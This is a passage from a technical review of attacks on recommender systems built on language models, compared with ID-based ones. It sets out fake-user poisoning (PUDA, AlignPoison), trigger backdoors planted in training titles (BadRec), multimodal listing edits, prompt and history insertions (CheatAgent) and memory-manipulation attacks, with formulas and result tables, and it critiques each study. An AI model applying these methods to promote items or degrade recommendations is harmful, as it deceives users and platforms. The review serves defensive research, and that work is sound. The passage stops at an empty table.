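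2. **Train the surrogate.** The program changes the observed histories slightly, by swapping or deleting items, for example. It asks the real recommender for its next recommendation after each altered history. The surrogate trains on these answers and on the original histories, with the inferred instruction as its prompt.
3. **Rewrite the title.** GPT-4o studies the titles of popular items and of other items that the surrogate recommends often. It rewrites the target's title in their style while keeping its core name. A similarity check limits how far the new title can depart from the original.
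4. **Generate fake histories.** Each fake user begins with a popular item. At every step, the program takes the surrogate's recommendations and adds the target items and some of the most popular products. From this pool, it picks the item that makes the history's text most similar to the average real history.

The attacker retrains the surrogate on the fake histories to check that they help, then uses them against the real system.

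Several details make the attack less precise than this outline suggests. The first stage scores an instruction by how well it predicts customers' choices, so the highest-scoring instruction may not be the one the platform uses. In the second stage, an outsider who wants to see the recommendations for an altered history needs an account with that history, unless the platform offers a service that accepts any history. In the last stage, the target is available at every step, but the selection rule, as published, favours only realism, so a fake user might never buy the target.

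The attack also seems to enforce its similarity limit loosely. In the paper's example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" becomes "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The threshold for beauty products requires the two titles to share at least 70% of their distinct words, but these share less than half. The program returns the best title found so far when it runs out of attempts, which may have happened here.

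Zhao and colleagues tested PUDA on SPRec, a recommender built on a Llama model with three billion parameters. The surrogate model had one billion parameters and was trained on 20% of the interactions. The targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset, and the number of fake accounts was 2% of the number of real users. The table gives the targets' hit ratio in the top 50 as a percentage. For the older text attacks, the second figure is the hit ratio with Random fake users added. The last row gives the average item's exposure, calculated from the catalogue size.

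| Attack | Beauty | Goodreads (books) | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0 | 0.084 |
| TextFooler, alone / with fake users | 0.016 / 0.024 | 0.059 / 0.056 | 0.106 / 0.116 |
| DeepWordBug, alone / with fake users | 0.032 / 0.045 | 0.019 / 0.038 | 0.127 / 0.130 |
| PuncAttack, alone / with fake users | 0.024 / 0.032 | 0.066 / 0.055 | 0.127 / 0.147 |
| BertAttack, alone / with fake users | 0.020 / 0.024 | 0.038 / 0.047 | 0.095 / 0.121 |
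| PUDA | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.164 |
| Average item, no attack | 0.092 | 1.232 | 0.156 |

On beauty products, PUDA nearly tripled the hit ratio, from 0.0317% to 0.0927%. If the ratio is averaged over all 40,226 users, the typical target product went from about 13 users' recommendation lists to about 37. However, many of the beauty figures are multiples of about 0.0079%, or one in 12,600, which suggests a smaller test group. With 12,600 users, the rise would be from 4 lists to about 12.

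Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they averaged the results, and two of their figures appear inconsistent. PUDA's NDCG@10 on beauty products (0.0408%) is higher than its hit ratio in the top ten (0.0405%). This is impossible under the usual definitions, because a target in the top ten counts as 1 in the hit ratio and at most 1 in NDCG.

On either reading, the attack reached few people. It used about 805 fake accounts on the beauty data. If the hit ratio is an average over the five targets and all users, those accounts gained the targets about 120 places in total on real users' recommendation lists, or one for every seven accounts. The attack made very obscure beauty products and games about as visible as average ones. On Goodreads, the targets still got only about a twentieth of the average exposure.

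Title edits alone were weak attacks and sometimes counterproductive. On beauty products, TextFooler halved the hit ratio, PuncAttack and BertAttack also lowered it, and DeepWordBug left it unchanged. On the other two datasets, all four edits helped the attack slightly. Adding Random fake users to the title edits improved the attack's result in 10 of 12 cases.

Zhao and colleagues write that PUDA was consistently the most effective attack, but on Goodreads it tied with PuncAttack, which used no fake accounts. There is no PUDA result for fake users without a new title, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two. In a separate test, exposure rose on all three datasets as the budget grew from 0.5% to 2%, which suggests that the fake histories help.

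### Putting the target after a popular item

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) got much larger effects with smaller budgets by controlling the order of the fake purchases. The main system they attacked used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model from Alibaba. The system turns each product's text into a short code called a semantic ID, and the language model generates the code of the next item. The attacker can't edit any text and can only add fake purchase histories.

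Each fake history ends with a popular item, like the coffee grinder in the earlier shop example, followed immediately by the target. In one case, the popular item was a digital caliper and the target was an obscure metal clamp. For a customer who had just bought the caliper, the clamp rose from outside the top 50 recommendations to first place.

The rest of the history also matters. The AlignPoison method queries the recommender to find short openings, written *Q*, of up to two items. A good opening consists of items that the system recommends often, and it leads the system to recommend the popular item next. These two signals multiply to give a score *U(Q)*, and each opening gets a share of the fake histories equal to

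$$\pi(Q) = \frac{\exp(U(Q)/\alpha)}{\sum_{Q'} \exp(U(Q')/\alpha)}$$

A small α concentrates the budget on the best openings, while a large one spreads it more evenly.

The researchers measured how often the target item appeared in the top ten for people whose latest item was the popular one paired with it. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was than in the unattacked model when fake histories made up 0.5% or 1% of the training set. The datasets are industrial and office products from Amazon and short videos from MicroLens.

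| Fake histories | Industrial, 0.5% | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | Videos, 0.5% | Videos, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, then target | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random items, popular item, target | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| AlignPoison | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

Inserting one popular item before the target made an attack that had done almost nothing work in every test. For industrial and office products, choosing the opening carefully added less than the popular item did, and in one case only 0.4 points. For videos it added more, with gains of 11.9 and 13.2 points compared with 11.3 and 8.5 from the popular item. The attack also worked on a Llama model with one billion parameters, where AlignPoison raised the top-ten rate for videos by 18.7 points.

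These percentages can't be compared with an exposure rate over all users, because they exclude users whose latest item was something else. The measure also disadvantages the plain Random attack by ignoring any successes it had after other items. Still, a recommender that resists random fake histories can be fooled by better-designed ones. An attack also need not cause the accuracy loss seen in *Stealthy Attack*. For users whose history didn't end with one of the paired popular items, recommendation quality stayed stable on both Amazon datasets and dropped slightly on the video data.

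The semantic IDs may partly explain the large gains. A model that generates item codes can learn that one code follows the caliper's, without raising every similar clamp as much. RecFormer has no item codes to memorize, so these results may not carry over to it. Testing the same ordered histories on RecFormer would show how much of its apparent resistance comes from how it represents items.

### What a same-budget test would need

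No published study seems to have attacked an ID-based recommender and a language-model recommender with the same fake users, targets and data. In October 2026, Zhang, Duan and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether recommenders that generate item codes inherit, reduce or amplify the poisoning risks of older systems. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues also finds that evaluation methods in research on trustworthy language-model recommenders are fragmented and often inconsistent.

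A rough comparison across studies suggests that language-model recommenders are harder to poison. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments on matrix factorization, 10 fake accounts for every 10,000 real users put the target on the top-20 lists of about 40 in every 10,000 randomly chosen users. PUDA, an attack on language-model recommenders, used 40 fake accounts per target for every 10,000 real users and added the target to about 6 in every 10,000 top-50 lists, even with a rewritten title. But the datasets, targets and attack methods all differed, and PUDA's fake users may not always have bought the target.

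The Agent4SR experiments by Gu and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of text. They used the same attack budget against matrix factorization and against systems that also use review text, but those systems differed in too many other ways to attribute the results to text alone.

An attack called DDSP has also been tested on both kinds of recommender, but in separate studies. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025), whose lead author also led the PUDA study, introduced it for conventional recommenders that predict a user's next item. The attack places the target in fake histories with a wide variety of other items. Zhang, Duan and colleagues later adapted DDSP to their Qwen recommender, where it raised the top-ten rate by at most 2.1 points unless they inserted the popular item.

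MoRec would allow a controlled comparison because it replaces the ID embeddings in SASRec, an ID-based recommender, with encodings of item text and leaves the rest of the design largely intact. Researchers could train both models on the same purchases, add the same fake histories and compare the target item's exposure over the full catalogue. They could also compare CoLLM with and without its ID embeddings in this way.

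The researchers would have to promote one target at a time, or at least report how many fake purchases each target received. They should also group the targets by their number of genuine purchases and their starting rank. Attack budgets from 0.05% to 5% of users would cover most of the range in existing studies.

A fair test would try the same fake users on both recommenders and also tune a separate attack for each, with the same number of accounts and queries. Xie and colleagues found that an attack tuned on one ID-based model was much less effective on three others, so fake users designed on SASRec might fail on MoRec even if MoRec is no harder to poison.

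Finally, each system would need several training runs without fake users and several with fake users who never buy the target item. If the target's exposure changes as much in those runs as it does under attack, the change comes from retraining, not the promotion.

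## Can poisoned training data plant a hidden trigger?

Unlike the fake-user attacks described above, a backdoor can promote an item that the attacker chooses after training. The poisoned model works normally until a secret string, called the trigger, appears in an item's title, and then it recommends that item to almost anyone.

The idea comes from attacks on classifiers, and Mao and colleagues cite BadNets as the seminal example. The BadNets attacker adds a pattern to a small random part of the training examples and changes their labels to a chosen one. The trained classifier then gives that label to anything containing the pattern. Ning, Fan and Li (2025) adapted this method to language-model recommenders with an attack called BadRec, described in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*.

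### BadRec's training data

The attacker picks a few items and adds the trigger to their titles. The attacker then creates fake users, whose histories are random clicks or copies of other users' histories, and makes one of the items with the trigger each fake user's next choice. The platform trains as usual on both the real and fake examples.

Every training example has a prompt *X*, which contains a history and a list of candidates, and an answer *Y*, the title of the item the user chose. With *n* real examples and *m* fake ones, marked with a tilde, training minimizes

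$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_\theta(X_i, Y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_\theta(\tilde X_j, \tilde Y_j)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *L* is the usual language-model loss, which falls as the model gives the tokens of the correct answer a higher probability. The poisoning rate is *m*/(*m* + *n*), so a rate of 1% means one fake example for every 99 real ones.

The formula suggests why so few fake examples can be enough. The fake histories have nothing to do with the marked items, so the trigger is the only reliable clue to the answers in the second sum. If no genuine title contains the trigger, the model can learn to follow it without making the first sum worse. An ordinary fake purchase doesn't have this advantage, because many real examples show users choosing something else.

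The trigger therefore has to be rare. Ning and colleagues illustrate the attack with "5v", as in "Camera_5v". This would be a poor trigger in a real electronics shop, where many chargers have 5V in their titles. In their experiments, they used "U+0D2E" (the code for a Unicode character, typed out), the word "Ethereal", and the sentence "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace". They put each trigger at the end of the title or at a random position in it.

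### Results on LLaRA and TALLRec

The main target was LLaRA, a hybrid recommender that puts an ID embedding next to each title in the prompt and picks one item from a list of candidates. In one example, the user has watched *Titanic*, *Roman Holiday* and *Gone with the Wind*, and the correct answer is *Waterloo Bridge*. When "U+0D2E" is added after the title *Braveheart*, the poisoned model picks that film instead.

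Ning and colleagues measured the attack success rate by adding the trigger to one randomly chosen candidate in each test. The poisoning rate was 1%, and the ranges in the table cover the three triggers and two positions.

| Result | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model picks the marked item | 0.8–7.4% | 0–1.1% | 1.2–3.0% |
| Poisoned model picks the marked item | 98.4–100% | 95.7–100% | 99.4–99.7% |
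| Accuracy without a trigger, clean model | 47.5% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy without a trigger, poisoned model | 46.7–52.1% | 43.2–47.4% | 42.9–47.4% |

The clean model rarely picked the marked item, so the strings don't lead a model to pick an item without the poisoning. Checking accuracy would not have exposed the attack, since 17 of the 18 poisoned models were more accurate than the clean model. Much of that increase may be due to chance, because the percentages imply only about 122 test cases for music and 95 for films, and training the same model twice can give different results.

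The success rates seem to leave out tests in which the model named something that wasn't on the list. The lowest rate, 95.7%, matches 89 successes among 93 valid answers from 95 tests. Counting the two invalid answers as failures would lower it to 93.7%, and the attack would still be very effective.

Ning and colleagues also attacked TALLRec, which answers "Yes" or "No" about one item at a time. They trained it on 16 examples and poisoned one, or about 6% of the data rather than 1%. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger changed the answer from "No" to "Yes", and they report that all three kinds of trigger worked. This is a weaker test because TALLRec learns little from 16 examples, so many of the attacked model's "No" answers may already have been close to "Yes".

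### Candidate lists and insiders

LLaRA chose from a short list that already included the marked item. A shop with thousands of products would need an earlier stage to select the candidates, like the retrieval stage in Nazary and colleagues' film recommender. If a separate model does that job, BadRec's trigger wouldn't help an item get onto the list, so a 99% success rate doesn't mean 99% of a shop's users would see the item.

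Each test also had only one marked item. If several sellers used the same trigger, their products would compete for the same recommendation.

In the BadRec scenario, Ning and colleagues imagine an engineer or data scientist at Amazon who plants the trigger and then trades it to retailers. They also mention companies that outsource training or build on open models, which gives outsiders a chance to tamper with the system.

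A seller could in principle carry out the attack without inside help, since it requires only edited titles and fake purchases. But poisoning 1% of a million training examples would take 10,000 fake ones, and Ning and colleagues don't report results for LLaRA at a lower rate. The seller's listings would also have to display the trigger publicly before training. That would give the platform a chance to find it, for example with P-Scanner, a filter from the same study that looks for text that doesn't belong in a title.

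### The equivalent in an ID-based system

In an ID-based recommender, the trigger has to be in the interaction data instead of a title. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a single fake user as the trigger.

They attacked LightGCN, which treats users and items as points in a network and purchases as the links between them. It computes each item's vector from the vectors of its buyers, over several rounds:

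$$h_i^{(k)} = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{buyers of } i} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_u}}$$

Here *k* is the round, and $d_i$ and $d_u$ are the numbers of links the item and the user have. A new buyer adds one term to this sum. If that buyer's vector points towards a chosen group of users, the item's vector moves towards them too.

A small neural network generates the fake user's vector from the average vector of the target items. Li and colleagues train this network together with the recommender. The combined loss is lower when the targets outrank similar items with the fake user present. It also includes the ordinary recommendation loss and a term that keeps these items from drifting away from the chosen users before the fake user is added.

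Linking the fake user to all 20 target items brought targets into the top ten for at least 99% of the chosen users on all four datasets. The targets filled 71% of the top-ten slots on Yelp, 87% on Amazon books, 89% on MovieLens and 92% on Gowalla, a site where users check in at places they visit. Before the fake user joined, the poisoned model was 1% to 8% less accurate than a clean model, with the largest loss on Amazon books.

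This shows that a backdoor doesn't require text, but the ID-based version is harder to use. Any seller who knows BadRec's trigger can type it into a title. In a system that uses LightGCN, someone who registers an ordinary account can choose the account's purchases but not its vector, which the model learns from those purchases. The attacker would need inside access to insert the generated vector and to train the generator and the recommender together.

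An outsider could more easily use IndirectAD, the attack described earlier that ties the target item to another product, and aim it at a group of users with similar tastes. But the promotion starts as soon as the platform retrains the model, so the attacker can't keep it dormant and activate it later for a different item.

### AlignPoison: a purchase as the trigger

A trigger can also appear in the user's request. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) trained a general chat model to recommend a chosen brand, such as McDonald's, when a request contained the phrase "fast food". With 100 poisoned examples, or 10% of the training set, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 3.1.

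AlignPoison, the attack described earlier on a recommender that generates an item's code piece by piece, uses a popular product at the end of the user's purchase history as its trigger. Zhang and colleagues placed the target right after that product in their fake histories and measured how often users who had just chosen the product saw the target.

The codes help to explain how the attack can single out one item. In the example with the digital caliper and the metal clamp, the clamp's code is 193, 239, 110. For a customer with history *H*, the model's probability of recommending it is

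$$P(193 \mid H)\;\times\;P(239 \mid H, 193)\;\times\;P(110 \mid H, 193, 239)$$

Similar products can share part of a code. For instance, the codes for the caliper and a digital angle gauge both begin with 104. Fake purchases of the clamp may therefore also help other items whose codes begin with 193, but the last two numbers direct the effect towards the clamp.

The attack needs few fake histories for each trigger item. Zhang and colleagues used the 20 most popular items as triggers and paired each with a different target from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. If a poisoning budget of 1% refers to the 39,304 training examples in the office data, it comes to about 400 fake histories, or roughly 20 per pair. The most popular office product appears more than 1,800 times in the real data, but what real customers buy next after buying it is probably spread over many products. Twenty fake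 histories with the same next purchase could therefore be enough to put the target among the ten most likely.

The items before the popular product also affect the result. The next table shows how much the attack raised the target's top-three rate for office products, with a budget of 0.5%.

| How the attacker chose the opening items | Gain in top-three rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| At random | 10.0 |
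| By how often the system recommends them | 4.8 |
| By how strongly they lead to the popular product | 11.2 |
| By both | 16.6 |

Choosing openings by how often the system recommends them was worse than choosing at random, and neither signal helped much alone. But finding good openings takes relatively few queries. On the video data, the attack raised the top-ten rate by 22.5 points when limited to 100 queries and by 23.2 points with the full search.

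The evidence that this is a true backdoor is incomplete. A backdoor should have no effect when the trigger is absent, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often users saw the target when their history didn't end with a trigger product. They acknowledge that a higher rate after the popular product doesn't prove that the effect is limited to those histories.

They also didn't attack an ID-based recommender for comparison. SASRec, which predicts the next item from a sequence of item IDs, could plausibly learn the same false sequence, because neither the trigger nor the target has to be text. The IndirectAD results don't show whether it would, because they cover whole groups of users, whether or not those users had chosen the other product.

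### VENOMREC: poisoned text and images

Poisoned content can also promote an item without a hidden trigger. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks VIP5, a version of P5 that takes in product images as well as text. The attacker controls 0.1% of users, or about 39 in the clothing data. These users' purchases, reviews and pictures all enter the training data. The attacker knows which public language and image models VIP5 is built on, but doesn't know VIP5's parameters.

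VENOMREC imitates popular items, as TextSimu does, but with pictures as well as words. It averages the encodings of popular products in the target's category to get a destination $z^*$, then edits the target's text *t* and image *v* to minimize

$$1 - \cos\big(\phi(t, v),\, z^*\big)$$

where φ is a public model that encodes text and image together. The program finds the words and image regions that most influence the combined encoding. It alternates between editing the two, and rejects new words that fit the picture much less well. According to the published formula, it changes the image's encoded features, so a real attacker would still have to produce a picture with those features.

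The table gives the target's exposure rate in the top 20. Each of the first three rows shows the best result among attacks of that kind.

| Attack on VIP5, 0.1% of users | Clothing | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake interactions only | 13.3% | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| Edited text only | 5.7% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| Edited images only | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| VENOMREC | 71.7% | 58.4% | 86.7% |

Guan and colleagues argue that an unedited picture limits the effect of edited text, and vice versa, so both have to change together. Their clothing results partly support this. Fake purchase histories that placed the unedited target near popular items gave an exposure rate of 26.7%. Editing the images raised it to 41.7%, editing the text as well raised it to 56.2%, and coordinating the two kinds of edit raised it to 71.7%. The fake histories alone therefore account for more than a third of the final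 figure, and they were better designed than the simple fake-interaction attacks, doing twice as well as the best of them.

Results for a larger version of VIP5 contradict the claim that fake interactions have little effect. On toys, adding the target item at random positions in users' histories gave it an exposure rate of 95.4%, almost as high as VENOMREC's 96.5%. The random insertions used about 19 users, far fewer than the 100 fake accounts that barely affected RecFormer's toy recommendations in *Stealthy Attack*.

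Some of that contrast probably comes from how the studies ranked items. The smaller VIP5 put the correct clothing item in the top 20 for 34% of users. That would be remarkable if it had ranked all 23,033 items, which suggests it ranked a short list of candidates, like the 100-item lists used to test P5. If the target had been on every such list, a random ranking would have put it in the top 20 a fifth of the time, yet Guan and colleagues report an exposure rate of exactly zero before every attack. They don't explain how they built the lists, so it is hard to tell what these rates would mean in a real shop.

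The main clothing result also seems to describe a single target item, since it is identical to the one-target result in a separate test. The average exposure rate fell to 29.0% with three targets and 13.0% with five. A larger budget raised the target's top-five exposure rate from about 3% with 0.05% of users to 11.6% with 0.1% and 85.4% with 0.7%.

Guan and colleagues then attacked DiffMM, a recommender that uses text and images but isn't built on a language model. VENOMREC's top-20 exposure rate was 63.4% for clothing, 88.7% for sports goods and 89.6% for toys, about as high as on VIP5, so the attack doesn't depend on a language model making the recommendation. The researchers didn't test a purely ID-based system, where only the fake purchases could help the target.

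## Can changes to the prompt or a user's history mislead the model?

The attacks described so far change a listing or the training data, so they can reach many users at once. An attacker can instead change the model's input for a single recommendation to one user. This input includes the user's history in both language-model and ID-based sequential recommenders, but only a language-model recommender also has a prompt whose wording the attacker can alter.

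Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CheatAgent*, attacked P5 and TALLRec in this way. They presented the work in August 2024, the same month as *Stealthy Attack*, and each team believed it was the first to study how vulnerable these systems are. Unlike *Stealthy Attack*, which promotes items, *CheatAgent* is designed to make the recommendations worse.

### How CheatAgent chooses what to insert

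One P5 prompt in the study asks for the top recommended item for User_637, who has interacted with item_1009 and several others. The correct answer, item_1072, is what the user chose next. Let *X* be the original prompt, *Y* the correct answer and $\hat X$ the altered prompt. The attack looks for

$$\max_{\hat X}\; L(\hat X, Y) \quad \text{with at most } \Delta \text{ insertions}, \qquad L(\hat X, Y) = -\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t} \log p(Y_t \mid \hat X, Y_{<t})$$

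Here *L* is the usual language-model loss, which the attacker wants to raise. Ning and colleagues set Δ to 3, and each insertion can be a word in the instruction or an item in the history. The search has four steps:

1. **Find the sensitive positions.** The program masks each token in turn and records how much the loss rises. If masking a token cuts the probability of a one-token answer from 0.30 to 0.10, the loss rises from 1.20 to 2.30, so the token's importance is 1.10. In the history, the program masks pairs of items and inserts new ones between them, which worked slightly better.
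2. **Propose insertions.** The program asks T5, the language model that P5 is built on, for words that would change the prediction or for items that the user wouldn't like. It puts a prefix of adjustable numbers before this request. It tries ten random prefixes, gets ten proposals from each, and keeps the prefix that led to the most damaging one.
3. **Refine the prefix.** T5 makes new proposals. The program adjusts the prefix to make proposals that match or beat the previous best more likely, and the others less likely.
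4. **Choose the final insertion.** The program picks the proposal with the highest loss, with a small bonus for keeping the prompt similar to the original.

On MovieLens films, the full method cut the share of users for whom P5 ranked the right film in its top ten from 30.6% to 11.3%. The share fell only to 20.4% when the program put its insertions at random positions, and only to 25.9% when it put random tokens at the sensitive positions. Skipping the refinement step weakened the attack by less than one percentage point.

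Ning and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the language model's knowledge and reasoning. This is doubtful for P5, because its prompts identify items only by number, and T5 can't infer a user's tastes from "item_1009". Testing many proposed changes on the victim model probably contributes more.

### Words in the prompt and items in the history

The original study doesn't report how many of the three insertions were words and how many were items. In a later study, *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025), three of the same researchers, Ning, Fan and Li, limited CheatAgent to inserting items to test a filter for altered histories. Both studies report the same accuracy for P5 before the attack, so their results are comparable.

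The table gives P5's top-ten hit ratio, the percentage of cases in which its top ten recommendations included the item the user actually chose. P5 numbered the items either at random or in sequence, which gives nearby numbers to items chosen one after another.

| Change to the input | Films, in sequence | Music, in sequence | Taobao shop, in sequence | Films, random | Music, random | Taobao shop, random |
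|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 6.1 | 17.0 | 15.3 | 2.5 | 18.0 |
| "Not" added to the question | 28.2 | 4.8 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 3.0 | 17.6 |
| Random words | 28.0 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 2.2 | 18.0 |
| Random items | 29.4 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| CheatAgent, words or items | 11.3 | 2.6 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 13.2 |
| CheatAgent, items only | 11.7 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 12.2 |

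Access to the prompt's wording helped the attacker little. The items-only attack did more damage in four of the six columns, although an attacker with more options should never do worse. The extra options may have made the search harder.

Neither study tested CheatAgent with words alone, but the simpler changes suggest that the phrasing of the question has little effect on P5's recommendations. Adding "not" should reverse the question's meaning, yet P5 still put the user's actual choice in the top ten almost as often, and more often on the music data with random numbering. The music figures imply about 1,090 test users. With random numbering, P5 put the actual choice in the top ten for only 27 of them before any attack, so differences of a few users mean little.

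Random items also did limited damage, so most of CheatAgent's effect comes from the choice of items and positions. When music items were numbered in sequence, one well-chosen item cut the hit ratio from 6.1% to 3.9%, and five cut it to 2.1%. Another attack in the later study, which also uses a language model to generate the changes, reduced it to 1.5%.

Giving P5 item numbers instead of titles, which blocks title edits, therefore doesn't protect users' histories.

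CheatAgent also lowered TALLRec's AUC on film data in a test on 1,000 randomly selected users. TALLRec does use titles, so the attack doesn't depend on how the recommender names items.

Ning and colleagues call the percentage fall in accuracy the "attack success rate", but trigger studies use that name for a different measure. A 63% fall in P5's hit ratio on films means that the right film often dropped out of the top ten. The figure doesn't show what replaced that film, so it can't be compared with a promoted item's gain in exposure.

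### Who could make these changes?

Ning and colleagues concede that an attacker may be unable to change the prompt, which the operator writes. In the scenario they defend as plausible, the "attacker" is the system's owner, who checks for weaknesses before launch. They give the example of a shopper who types a stray "a" into Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The later study drops prompt changes as infeasible in practice, which fits Zhao and colleagues' objection to assuming access to the prompt.

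An outsider has a better chance of changing a user's history than the prompt, but not in the way CheatAgent does. CheatAgent needs the model's output probabilities and about 490 queries for each altered prompt, so attacking all 6,040 users in the MovieLens data would take about three million queries. It can also insert an item between two old purchases, whereas someone who takes over an account can normally only add new activity at the end.

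Another problem is that the objective includes *Y*, the item the user will choose next. The researchers know *Y* from held-out data, but nobody knows it when a live system makes a recommendation. An attacker could use the system's own top recommendation instead, though neither study tests this. The CheatAgent results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how well an attack would work on a live system.

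The later study suggests clickbait as a realistic way to add items to users' histories. A seller posts a listing with an enticing picture and title, and people click on it even though they don't care about the item. The seller doesn't need access to anyone's account but can't tailor the item or its position to each user, so the random-item results are probably a better guide to the damage than CheatAgent's.

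Some newer systems keep a memory of each user and update it as the user interacts with items, and attackers can exploit these updates too. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes DrunkAgent, which uses inconspicuous text triggers to manipulate the updates and create a lasting bias towards target items. *VirusCascade* (2026) also tries to promote an item in such a system. The attacker can't alter the model's training, and uses merchant content and user activity that should look ordinary. The study measures the promotion after the attacker's interactions have ended, so the effect has to persist. Both attacks are closer to what a seller would want than CheatAgent is, because they promote a particular item.

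### False clicks in ID-based recommenders

Researchers had shown that altered histories could mislead ID-based recommenders well before CheatAgent. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) promoted chosen items by adding false activity to the end of users' histories, an attack called profile pollution. It works without retraining the model, but only for users whose histories the attacker can change.

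Yue and colleagues assume that the attacker has infected the user's device with malware. They also cite earlier work that used cross-site request forgery to add false views to people's histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search. In this kind of attack, a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in.

The attacker first needs a copy of the recommender. To build one, a program picks a random item, requests recommendations from the real system, adds one of them to the history and repeats the process. It generates 5,000 artificial histories this way, then trains the copy to rank items in the same order as the real system. On average, the copies shared 57% of the original models' top-ten recommendations. The paper counts each history as one query, but the program needs a new list of recommendations after every item. With histories of up to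 200 films or 50 products, the attack could require a million lists for films and 250,000 for products.

The attacker then uses the copy to choose the false clicks. The program adds the target item to the history and moves the vectors of the items in the history in the direction that makes the target a more likely recommendation:

$$\tilde z' = \tilde z - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde z} L(\tilde z, t)\big)$$

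Here $\tilde z$ contains the items' vectors, *t* is the target, ε is the step size, and *L* falls as the copy gives the target a higher probability. The new vector probably won't match any real item exactly, so the program finds the ten closest items, tests each on the copy and keeps the best. It repeats this for every false click.

Yue and colleagues attacked three recommenders that use only item IDs: NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec. Despite its name, BERT4Rec isn't a pretrained language model. They added two false clicks to each user's Amazon beauty history. The table gives NDCG@10 for the target item before and after the attack. The score is 1 if the item ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third and 0 if it misses the top ten.

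| Target items | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 20% | 0.261 → 0.650 | 0.246 → 0.825 | 0.260 → 0.521 |
| Middle 60% | 0.023 → 0.106 | 0.030 → 0.556 | 0.027 → 0.105 |
| Least popular 20% | 0.002 → 0.001 | 0.009 → 0.557 | 0.002 → 0.010 |

SASRec was by far the easiest model to mislead, and the attack barely moved the least popular products on the other two models. On MovieLens, ten false clicks raised even the least popular films from below 0.01 to at least 0.70 on all three models.

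These scores overstate what shoppers would see, because the researchers ranked each target against only 100 random items. A target that placed third in that test would rank behind about 1,100 of the 54,542 beauty products. The method can also include the target itself among the false clicks, which would keep it from being recommended on a site that leaves out items people have already viewed.

*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "profile pollution" for a different attack, which is a form of data poisoning. The researchers replace a few items in real users' training histories with the target and then retrain the model. Their method, CREAT, learns by trial and error which items to replace. It is rewarded for putting the target among items unlike it and for keeping the altered histories statistically close to the originals.

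On beauty products, CREAT raised the target's top-ten hit ratio from 0.3% to 15.0% on NARM and from zero to 26.0% on BERT4Rec. These figures are uncertain, because a separate test of each part of the method reports 56.3% for the full attack on NARM with the same products. Su and colleagues didn't attack a language-model recommender.

### The same noise in both kinds of recommender

The closest thing to a direct comparison uses random changes rather than an attack. In *LLM4DSR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced each item in users' histories with a random one at a fixed probability. They tested SASRec, BERT4Rec and LLaRA. LLaRA, the hybrid recommender that BadRec later attacked, ranked the full catalogue. The table shows how far NDCG@20 fell at a probability of 10%, calculated from their results with and without the added noise.

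| Recommender | Video games | Toys | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (ID-based) | 16% | 27% | 17% |
| BERT4Rec (ID-based) | 24% | 27% | 17% |
| LLaRA (hybrid) | 23% | 32% | 17% |

Neither kind of recommender was clearly more robust. LLaRA lost more accuracy than SASRec on games and toys, and about the same on films. But with 20% noise on games, SASRec lost more, 41% compared with 36% for LLaRA.

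The test doesn't isolate the effect of changes made at the moment of recommendation, because the training data contained noise too. The researchers also added the noise before dividing the histories into test cases, so about a tenth of the "correct" answers were probably random. That alone would lower any model's score by roughly 10%.

Random replacements were also spread across the whole history, while false clicks come at the end. Clicks there may affect the two kinds of recommender differently. *Beyond Utility* (2024) found that language models gained most of their accuracy from the latest one or two items and often peaked with fewer than ten, while conventional models kept improving as the history grew. Two false clicks could therefore displace most of the information a language model uses. But two false clicks were also enough to mislead SASRec, so an ID-based model isn't necessarily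 safer. To show which kind is easier to mislead, a test could add the same number of false clicks to the same users' histories, with the same target items and a separate search for each model.

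## Does keeping user and item IDs in the model reduce the risk from text?

A title edit works by changing the item's encoding, so it should have less effect on a recommender that also scores items by their purchase records. Researchers often make the related argument that relying on text increases the risk. In *Stealthy Attack*, Zhang and colleagues write that language-model recommenders are more vulnerable because of their emphasis on item text. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues includes heavier dependence on text among the features that give attackers more ways in. The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from comparing models that differ in much more than their use of text.

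### Four text-only recommenders in order

In the TextSimu study, Wang and colleagues conclude that text attacks work better on recommenders that rely more on text. They rank RecFormer first, followed by UniSRec, ZESRec and MoRec. The table gives the target's top-50 hit ratio after the TextSimu attack.

| Recommender | Beauty | Instruments | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
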